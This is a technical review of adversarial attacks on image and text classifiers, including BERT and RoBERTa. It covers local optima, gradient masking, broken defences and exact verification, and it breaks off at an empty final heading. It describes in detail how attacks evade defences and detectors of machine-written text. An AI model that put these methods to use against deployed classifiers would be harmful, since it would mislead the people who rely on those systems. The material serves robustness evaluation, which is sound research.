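# Local Optima and Global Search in Black-Box Adversarial Attacks

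## Adversarial attack as search, and the argument about local optima

An adversarial attack searches for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers look for these perturbations mostly to learn how a model behaves in the worst case, which its accuracy on ordinary data does not show. Each perturbation must stay within a perturbation limit, such as a maximum shift per pixel or a maximum number of replaced words. There are usually far too many candidates within that limit to try them all, so every attack takes some shortcut. A common argument is that the shortcuts that need the least computation stop at a local optimum (a candidate that no allowed single step improves) even though more damaging perturbations exist elsewhere.

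Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record and is too small a change for a person to see. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

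In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a text model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Given the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", the model predicted with 86% confidence that "A runner wants to head for the finish line" follows. Changing "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence switched the prediction to "contradiction", at 43% confidence. Text attackers try to preserve a sentence's meaning because they can't hide a changed word as they can a changed pixel.

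### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the model and $S(x)$ for the search space, the set of all perturbed inputs that the limits and constraints allow. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

where $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *Parseval Networks* (2017) goes as far as defining an adversarial example as the solution to this problem, the point of highest loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

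For images, $S(x)$ is typically a box in which each pixel value may move by at most $\epsilon$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the box has 3,072 dimensions. For text, $S(x)$ is a long but finite list. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes each give $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts. Twenty words with five substitutes each give about 3.7 quadrillion.

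An attacker doesn't need to search when the model is logistic regression, which decides between two classes by a weighted sum of the pixels. The sign of each pixel's weight shows which direction raises the loss, so the attacker can move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. This shifts the sum by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, the largest shift possible within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, to a model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Local optima matter only when the model is not linear, because the gradient then changes from point to point and a direction that raises the loss at one point may lower it a little further on.

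Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for that harder case. With a per-pixel limit, it usually starts at a random point in the box and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss. Taking the sign keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the box back to the nearest permitted value. If $\epsilon$ is 0.03, a pixel that began at 0.50 and is now at 0.54 goes back to 0.53. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attacker is increasing the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative. The panda picture was made with a single step of this kind, with $\alpha$ equal to $\epsilon$. Several smaller steps with clipping work better than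 one large step, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* about an earlier method that differs from PGD only in details.

### What the attacker can see

PGD needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can look inside the model. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits candidates and sees only the output probabilities. In a decision-based attack, which many papers call "hard-label", the attacker sees only the final label. This makes search difficult, because the attacker gets no sign of being close until the label changes. One way around this, used by the Boundary Attack, is to start with an input so heavily altered that the model already gets it wrong, then move along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Score-based and decision-based attacks are both called "black-box", and attackers usually have a query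 budget, which limits how many times they may ask the model for an output.

Gradient methods are only loosely tied to white-box access, and evolutionary methods to black-box access. A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time and observing the probabilities, which takes more than 3,000 queries per gradient for the small image above. Estimating it from random samples takes far fewer queries; Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, cite a reduction of two to three orders of magnitude. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, run an evolutionary attack with full white-box access and use gradients to combine candidates. A comparison between a white-box PGD attack and a score-based genetic one therefore varies both how the attacker searches and what the attacker knows.

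### Three meanings of "strongest"

The argument about local optima is that local methods miss the strongest perturbations. Researchers use "strongest", or similar words, to mean three different things.

The simplest goal is to find a change within a fixed limit that causes an error. All such changes count equally, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds one. A second goal is to find the highest loss within the limit, which is the problem as written above. The third is to find the smallest change that causes an error.

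On a single input, a candidate with a higher loss can fail where one with a lower loss succeeds. Suppose a model chooses among three classes. If one candidate leaves the correct class at 40% and the other two at 30% each, the loss is 0.92 and the model is still right. If another leaves the correct class at 48% and pushes one rival to 52%, the loss is lower, at 0.73, but the model is wrong. Zarzecki and Arabas's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, provide a weak example. At their tightest limit, the Grey Wolf Optimizer reached a mean loss of 0.19 and fooled the model on no image, while a classical evolutionary algorithm reached 0.18 and succeeded in 2.6% of attacks. The spread of the losses is more than twenty times the gap between those means, so the results can't rank the algorithms, but they do show that mean loss and success rate need not agree.

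There is much clearer evidence that the attack that succeeds most often may not be the one that changes the text least. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on RoBERTa, a language model that its developers had hardened by training on adversarial examples. On the longest texts, BeamAttack succeeded every time, with an average character similarity to the original of 0.91 (1 means identical). DeepWordBug, which edits characters, scored 1.00 on similarity but succeeded on only 21% of the texts. That comparison is a little unfair, since DeepWordBug's similarity score seems to cover only the texts on which it succeeded. OpenFact, the top entry in a 2024 competition on the same tasks, is a better comparison. It succeeded on 99% of the texts with a similarity of 0.97, so BeamAttack's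 success rate was one percentage point higher, but it made clearly larger changes.

Some attacks were never meant to find the smallest change. The one-step attack behind the panda picture is designed to change the image as much as the limit allows, and Carlini and Wagner stress that Goodfellow's group built it for speed. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, make the same distinction for attacks on the explanations that software gives for a model's predictions. They argue that greedy searches work well for showing that a harmful change exists but poorly for finding the fewest words that need replacing. In their illustration, replacing four words cut the similarity between the old and new explanations to 26.5%, but replacing just one of those four cut it to 28.9%.

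Some attacks also pursue two goals at once. Zarzecki and Arabas combine the loss with a penalty for large perturbations, whose weight the user sets. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) score success rate and the share of changed words separately and look for good compromises between them. A claim that one search "beats" another on a blended objective has to be broken down by goal before it bears on any of the three meanings.

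### The argument in five premises

The argument involves three families of search. Gradient search repeatedly computes the direction that raises the loss fastest at the current candidate and takes a small step in that direction. PGD is the usual example.

Greedy search makes the single change that appears best at each step and never undoes it. In text attacks, this usually means replacing one word after another until the model's predicted label changes.

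Population-based search keeps many candidates and uses them to generate new ones with some random variation, giving better candidates more influence. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization are the common kinds.

Papers often justify using populations in a sentence of motivation. Kim and colleagues credit evolutionary algorithms with "population diversity to escape local optima". Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, write that evolution strategies "can often bypass local optima that would trap traditional gradient-based methods". Their own method uses random perturbations to estimate a gradient and then steps along it, so it is a less clear-cut alternative to gradient search than they suggest. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, give a similar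 warning about gradient descent, though they search the inputs of an image generator and set no limit on the distance from an original picture. For text, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, found the existing black-box searches, including a genetic algorithm, neither efficient nor effective enough and proposed a particle swarm instead.

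Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. The search space has several local optima. Zarzecki and Arabas infer this from repeated runs of a simple random local search, which ended at different perturbations of the same image. That is weak evidence. Their search stops enlarging the perturbation at the first error, so its runs would end in different places on a linear model too, where the loss has no false peaks.

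2. The optima differ materially in strength. Kim and colleagues ran PGD twice per image from different random starts and treated the two end points as distinct local optima. Both already fooled the model, so for a success rate it made no difference which one PGD reached. They could also join the two by a curve on which practically every point they checked fooled the model as well.

3. Greedy and gradient methods end at weak optima. Fazla and colleagues say that greedy search can lead to unnecessary word changes, and *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), on detectors of machine-written text, blames the "local optimality characteristic of greedy search" for the same waste. Both complaints concern the size of the change. A bloated perturbation that flips the label is still a success.

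4. Population-based search reaches stronger optima. Alzantot and colleagues made an early case for this on film reviews: their genetic attack succeeded on 97% and a greedy baseline on 52%, and the genetic attack changed fewer words (14.7% against 19%). The baseline, however, picked the word to replace at random and then chose the best substitute for it, which is a feeble sort of greed.

5. With the same search space and query budget, population-based search does so more often than cheaper remedies. Those remedies include restarting a local method from new random points, beam search (greedy search that keeps the best few candidates at each step instead of one) and a better loss function. Yoo and colleagues complain that new search algorithms often arrive together with a new search space, so that nobody can tell which of the two raised the success rate. The genetic attack on film reviews kept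 60 candidates for up to 20 rounds, and its inventors did not match the number of queries with the baseline's.

The first four premises alone do not justify using a population. If ten restarts of PGD find the same perturbations as a population-based search with a tenth of the queries, the local optima are real, but the remedy is to restart. Removing the unnecessary word changes in greedy text attacks takes even fewer queries. The method in *Iron Sharpens Iron* restores the original words one at a time and keeps each restoration if the attack still works.

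### Why a weak search misleads defenders

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed one proves very little, since the search may have missed it. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness within that search space, and a weaker search gives a bound that overstates robustness more. A search can miss a perturbation because of local optima or because of gradient masking, a model property that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial perturbations.

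Goodfellow and colleagues found an early case of an attack missing adversarial examples, whatever the cause. They trained a network for recognising handwritten digits on examples from their own one-step attack, and its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they tested it on perturbed images made for the original network, which had not had this training, the error rate was 19.6%. So at least 1.7% of the test images were classified correctly under the attack aimed at the new network but misclassified under the attack aimed at the original. The 17.9% figure therefore understated the new network's vulnerability, which they could tell without running a stronger search.

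The distortion can be far larger. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT language model trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using ten search methods that all chose from the same set of permitted word swaps. Success rates ran from 53.7% to 74.9%. A defender who used the weakest search would report that the model withstood 46% of attacks, compared with 25% for the strongest, a particle swarm. The swarm also used about 29,000 queries per review, compared with 94 for the weakest method, so the gap reflects the number of queries as well as the search method.

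Picking the search with the best average is also not enough. Chen and colleagues observe that different decision-based text attacks succeed on partly different inputs, and that a weaker attack may break some texts that a stronger one does not. They run three attacks in sequence on each text under a single query budget, and count the text as broken if any of them finds an acceptable perturbation.

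## What a local optimum is, and what only looks like one

An attack that fails to cause a misclassification may have stopped at a local optimum. It may also have followed a useless gradient, taken steps of the wrong length, or increased a loss that has little to do with misclassification. Anyone who blames local optima has to rule out these other causes first, because most of them take less work to fix than running a population-based search.

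### Definitions

Let $z$ be a candidate in the search space $S(x)$, with loss $L(z)$. In a continuous space, such as the box of permitted pixel values, $z$ is a local optimum if there is some radius $r > 0$ such that

$$L(z') \le L(z) \quad \text{for every } z' \in S(x) \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } z.$$

In a discrete space, such as a list of altered sentences, the attacker first decides which changes count as one step. Replacing a single word is the usual choice. If $N(z)$ is the set of candidates one step away, $z$ is a local optimum when $L(z') \le L(z)$ for every $z'$ in $N(z)$. The global optimum satisfies the same inequality for every $z'$ in $S(x)$. (Papers that treat the attack as minimisation write "local minimum" instead.)

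Whether a sentence is a local optimum depends on which changes the attacker may make at each step. An attacker who may replace two words at once will find fewer local optima than an attacker limited to single-word changes, but has many more neighbours to check at each step.

The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of starting points from which a local method leads to it. The basin depends on the method as well as the loss, since two attackers who start at the same point with different step sizes can end at different optima.

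The inequality allows ties, so every point inside a flat stretch of the loss also counts as a local optimum. These plateaus differ from peaks because comparing a candidate with its neighbours shows no difference, which leaves the search no basis for choosing a direction. At a peak, the same comparison shows that the neighbours are worse.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the attacker can change one number, $\delta$, which must stay between −1 and 1 and is 0 for the original input. The loss is a margin, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so the model makes an error wherever the loss is positive. Straight lines join these five points:

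| $\delta$ | −1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Gradient ascent with small steps from 0 goes right, because the loss rises in that direction, and stops at 0.5. The loss there is −0.1, so the model is still correct and the attack has failed. The global optimum is at −1, where the loss is 0.6. Starting points below −0.4, which make up 30% of the interval, lead to it. The other 70% is the basin of the weaker optimum at 0.5.

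The errors themselves take up less of the interval, 16%, because the loss is positive only below about −0.67. A random start followed by ascent is therefore almost twice as likely to succeed as a random guess.

The peak at 0.5 traps only a search that takes short steps. Suppose the attacker always moves by 1.5 in the direction of the gradient and clips the result to the permitted range. The first step goes from 0 to the edge of the range at 1. The loss there rises to the left, so the second step ends at −0.5, and the third reaches −1. With steps of exactly 1, the attacker would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Step size can thus cause a failure that looks like a local optimum or carry a search past a real one.

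### The same loss through a steep sigmoid

We can replace each loss value $m$ with $s = 1/(1 + e^{-100m})$, a steep sigmoid that squeezes every value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid always rises, so candidates keep their ranking. Both optima stay where they were, and the model makes the same errors, which now correspond to $s > 0.5$.

But the gradient just to the right of 0 falls from 0.6 to about $2.5 \times 10^{-16}$. An attacker who adds 0.1 times the gradient at each step used to move by 0.06 and would now need hundreds of trillions of steps to move a noticeable distance.

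Squeezing the loss harms this fixed-step attack most clearly when it starts at −0.5, in the good basin. From there, the attack finds an error in one step on the original loss but hardly moves on the squeezed one. The cause is gradient masking rather than a local optimum, since the loss rises all the way from the start to an error.

Two other kinds of attack do as well as before. PGD in its usual form uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still moves by the full step. A search that only ranks candidates, such as one that tries $\delta + 0.1$ and $\delta - 0.1$ and keeps the better one, makes the same choices because the order hasn't changed. Both still succeed from −0.5 and still stop at 0.5 when they start from 0. Ignoring the size of the gradient avoids this kind of masking but doesn't help an attack escape the local optimum.

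Finally, suppose the computer keeps only four decimal places. At the weaker peak, $s$ is 0.000045, which rounds to 0.0000, as does every other value of $s$ to the right of about −0.62, so 81% of the interval is a plateau. The computed gradient there is exactly zero, so its sign gives no direction, and a ranking search finds only ties. An attacker with white-box access can avoid the problem by reading $m$ before the sigmoid, but one who sees only the rounded score has to guess until a candidate falls outside the plateau.

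Both problems occur in real classifiers. Most compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Defensive distillation, an early defence, makes that difference much larger. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and reduced gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$. The probabilities of the wrong classes become so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*.

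Defensive distillation had not removed the errors. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the inputs to the softmax back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. With these changes, they got 96.4% of handwritten digits misclassified as a class of their choice.

Rounding can produce the same plateau when nobody intended a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, a ResNet-20, gave exactly zero gradient at PGD's first step on all 1,000 test bubbles, 500 filled and 500 empty. The paper also tested it with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, under a limit loose enough to allow any image. The classifier kept 100% accuracy when the loss was cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the loss was computed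 from the logits. Those attacks were white-box, but the classifier's output was also exactly 1 and 0, so a score-based attacker would have faced the same ties without access to the logits.

### Gradient masking in published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common masking was. The paper examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that follows from the defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed inputs, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

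Obfuscated gradients came in three forms, each with its own repair:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step function or causes numerical trouble. The attacker runs the model as it is but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomises the input or the network. The attacker averages over many random draws, a technique called EOT.
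- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros, and 0.69 has the same code, so the loss is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. The encoding's inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. Perturbations made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, even though this transfer attack used less information about the target. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

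They also listed five signs that something is wrong with a gradient attack:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack found none;
- a larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

These signs are more reliable evidence of a weak attack than of masking. The one-dimensional loss, taken before the sigmoid, has an accurate gradient of ordinary size, yet ascent from 0 still produces at least two of the signs. First, random sampling finds errors 16% of the time, while ascent finds none. Second, widening the limit from 0.5 to 1 brings those errors within range, but ascent still stops at 0.5.

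### Diagnosing a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, and gives an automatic test and a suggested repair for each.

| What goes wrong | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or undefined | Compute it at the input | Use a smooth substitute (BPDA) |
| The gradient is noisy | Check whether the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close by | Average over random draws (EOT) |
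| The attack finds an error, then moves on and returns a failure | Look for errors earlier on the path | Return the best candidate instead of the last |
| The attack stops too early | Check whether the last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| The attacker optimised against a substitute model | Check whether the perturbation fools the substitute but not the real model | Attack the whole defence |
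| The path leads to a region with no errors | Remove the perturbation limit and see whether the attack still fails | Change the loss |

Only the last row describes a bad local optimum, and its test can't distinguish one from other failures because it also gives a positive result on defensive distillation, where the gradient has vanished. The third row is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

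They re-tested seven defences on 100 inputs each. Others had already shown that the original evaluations of several of these defences were wrong. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For a defence built from several diverse networks, it fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. For distillation, it fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used logits. A defence that detects perturbed inputs had survived a PGD attack that used the raw gradient, as the fixed-step attacker does in the sigmoid example. Its robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1% when they normalised the gradient and doubled the number of steps. None of these three fixes to the attacks involved a wider search for other optima.

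Deep Neural Rejection, another of the seven defences, adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs. The attack's loss did not match the attacker's goal, because an attack that only drives an input away from the correct class can push it into the reject class, which is a success for the defender. Pintor and colleagues changed the attack to avoid that class, ran it for longer, and cut robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

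*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with a detector that flags images of low probability under a generative model. The detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD perturbations, but none when the researchers added the image's probability to the loss and ran PGD again.

Pintor and colleagues got a more worrying result when they tested six recent models with good reputations for robustness. On every model, APGD without a perturbation limit failed on at least two of the ten images they tried. Errors certainly exist in that setting, since the attacker could turn the image into a picture of something else. They conclude that the published robustness figures are unreliable. That may be right, but they did not find a stronger attack that lowered the figures, and an attack that fails far from the original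 image may still work well close to it.

### Checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the tests from 2018, though not all papers use the same ones. A common starting point is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that combines gradient methods with Square Attack, a score-based random search. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, runs AutoAttack automatically and flags an evaluation as suspect if Square Attack finds more errors than the gradient attacks do.

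*MemLoss* (2025) used AutoAttack and then ran PGD with more steps and restarts. Accuracy hardly fell, which the paper takes as a sign that the gradients are sound. This check is weak on its own, because extra steps also change nothing when the gradient is exactly zero, and restarts then help only if a random starting point happens to be close to an error.

*DRIFT* (2025) measured the gradient. Its median size was a moderate 1.67, and it closely matched the change in loss over small steps in random directions. This is good evidence against vanishing or incorrect gradients but no evidence against local optima. The one-dimensional loss passes the same test at 0.2, but ascent from there stops at the weaker peak.

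*Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress an image before classifying it. As a control, it replaced the gradient for one defence with random noise and got about the same result, so the real gradient had evidently carried little information.

Other papers rely on comparisons between attacks. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector does not show gradient masking because white-box attacks had a large effect and transfer attacks almost none, but it leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) takes the modest success rates of two black-box attacks, 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, as a sign of genuine robustness. Those attacks used about 2,850 and 1,920 queries on average, so a larger query budget might have raised these rates.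 *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with a testing tool, calls the treatment of gradient masking "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so whenever a black-box attack wins, the white-box attack could have been stronger. Uesato and colleagues define obscurity as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a given attack finds, averaged over inputs. In the one-dimensional example, ascent from 0 leaves an obscurity of 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7. A black-box win gives a lower bound on the obscurity but doesn't identify its cause.

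They looked for obscurity with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from scores alone. It picks a random direction $v$ in which every pixel goes up or down by the same small amount $c$, and computes

$$g = \frac{L(z + cv) - L(z - cv)}{2c}\, v.$$

The attacker averages many such estimates, takes a step, and repeats. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps, which can take more than 800,000 queries for one image.

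In tests by Uesato and colleagues, SPSA cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it, from 75% to 10%. Earlier attacks had failed partly because gradients vanish in the long clean-up process. Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient with BPDA, and their white-box attack cut accuracy to 9%. The one-point gap is not meaningful, because the two groups used different versions of the defence and Uesato's group tested only 100 images. But a gradient attack could also break PixelDefend once it had a usable gradient. SPSA also reduced the accuracy of a defence based on JPEG compression from 15% to 0%, and BPDA broke that defence too.

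SPSA's advantage over PGD disappeared on a model with informative gradients. An adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for another robust model, which kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA.

Logit pairing better supports the argument about local optima. These defences train a model to give similar logits to pairs of images, or to keep its logits small. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported that one version raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss around individual images and found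 that these defences can create many local maxima. They then measured accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| SPSA, 200 steps | 44.8% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
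| The same, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |

SPSA easily beats PGD with the default settings. But PGD with more and much larger steps beats SPSA while using a tiny fraction of the computation, and restarts nearly defeat both logit defences. For some digits, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to an error, as would happen if the strong optima had small basins of attraction. Mosbach and colleagues class this as gradient masking too, so the distinction is less sharp in the literature than in the one-dimensional example. It still matters in practice, because repairing the gradient wouldn't help if it already points uphill correctly but leads to a low peak.

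SPSA is a local method. It follows an estimated slope from one candidate and keeps no population, so its wins over PGD can't show that an attacker needs a population. In one case it won because its estimate of the slope was usable, and against logit pairing it won because PGD was badly tuned.

A black-box attack's win over a white-box attack would support the argument about local optima only if the white-box attack had passed several checks. Its gradient should match measured changes in the loss, its loss should reflect the actual goal, and it should have stopped improving with well-chosen steps. It should also have had as much computation for restarts as the black-box attack had for queries. If the black-box attack does worse, the result is even harder to interpret, because the search may have run out of queries or, as on the ballots, all the candidates it compared may have tied.

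## How far gradient attacks fall short of exact solutions

For a small enough network, a solver can determine whether any perturbation within the limit causes an error. Comparing its results with PGD's shows directly where PGD missed such a perturbation, without relying on indirect signs such as a black-box attack doing better. Researchers have made these comparisons since 2017, mostly on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. PGD usually missed a minority of the images for which such a perturbation existed, but on one network it missed 43%.

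### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

Most of these comparisons use networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The other parts of such a network are linear, so once we know which ReLUs are on, the whole network is a linear function. Maximizing a linear function under linear constraints is easy, but $N$ ReLUs have up to $2^N$ on-off patterns.

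A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU a variable $a$ that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Let $h$ be the ReLU's input and $r$ its output, and suppose that $h$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The constraints are then

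$$r \ge h, \quad r \ge 0, \quad r \le u a, \quad r \le h - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the second and third constraints force $r$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the first and fourth force $r$ to equal $h$. The program also contains the weighted sums between the layers, the perturbation limit, and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Given enough time, the solver either returns an adversarial example that meets every constraint or proves that none exists.

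The solver uses branch and bound, which rarely has to try every pattern. It first lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear but gives the attacker more freedom than the real network allows. If the attacker can't cause an error even with this extra freedom, the network is safe within the limit. If the relaxed problem has a solution, the solver checks whether it causes an error in the real network. If it doesn't, the solver picks one ReLU, treats its "on" and "off" cases as separate problems, and repeats these steps on each.

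The one-dimensional loss from the previous section is itself a small ReLU network:

$$L(\delta) = 0.6 - \tfrac{11}{6}(\delta + 1) + \tfrac{25}{12}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta + 0.4) + 0.35\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - 0.5)$$

Gradient ascent from 0 stopped at the lower peak at 0.5. The relaxed problem has a maximum of 0.6 at −1, where the real loss is also 0.6, so the solver finds the global optimum without splitting any ReLUs.

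Now suppose $\delta$ can't go below −0.6, as might happen with a pixel that is already nearly black. No errors remain in the range, but the relaxed problem reaches about 0.10 at $\delta = 0.5$, where the real loss is −0.1. The solver splits the first ReLU, which switches on at −0.4. When this ReLU is off, the loss is a straight line that never exceeds −0.13, and when it is on, the relaxed maximum is −0.05. Both values are negative, which proves that no perturbation in the range causes an error.

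Exact solvers can handle real networks when most of the ReLUs can't change state within the perturbation limit, because those ReLUs need no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network with 4,804 ReLUs, of which only about 121 might change state for a typical image. For over 95% of images, the solver finished without splitting any. A second network with the same layout, trained on PGD perturbations, had 546 ReLUs that might change state, and the solver took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first network.

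### How many errors PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues obtained an exact answer for all 10,000 MNIST test images on five networks. One of the networks had adversarial training, and the other four had certified training, which lowers a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Error with no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of breakable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
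| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. It excludes images that the network misclassified before any attack, since PGD did not cause those errors. On the first network, the gap between 4.11% and 4.38% is only 27 images, but only 249 correctly classified images were vulnerable to attack.

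The share of misses grows with $\epsilon$, but each $\epsilon$ had its own network, so $\epsilon$ may not be the only reason. When Tjeng and colleagues looked into the misses, they also ran PGD from only one random start per image, and restarts might have recovered some of them.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used a more thorough attack, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts. On the paper's best MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, PGD raised the error rate from 1.06% to 2.11%, while the solver's upper bound on the true rate was 2.23%. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, PGD raised the rate from 1.66% to 6.12%, and the upper bound was 8.05%. PGD therefore missed at most about 10% of the breakable images at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and at most about 30% at $\epsilon = 0.3$. These percentages are upper bounds because the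 paper counted an image as broken whenever the solver ran out of time.

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. With changes to each pixel limited to 8/255, they put the true error rate between 77.29% and 77.60%, compared with 76.52% under PGD. The network misclassified 73% of unaltered images, and PGD missed roughly a fifth of the correctly classified images that could be broken. Because its initial error rate was so high, the network is a poor guide to those people would use in practice.

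A solver that runs out of time can find fewer errors than PGD. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial solver with the free solver GLPK, it found errors on 3.50% of the images for the first network in the table, compared with 4.11% for PGD. GLPK reached the time limit on almost 4% of the images.

### Which errors PGD misses

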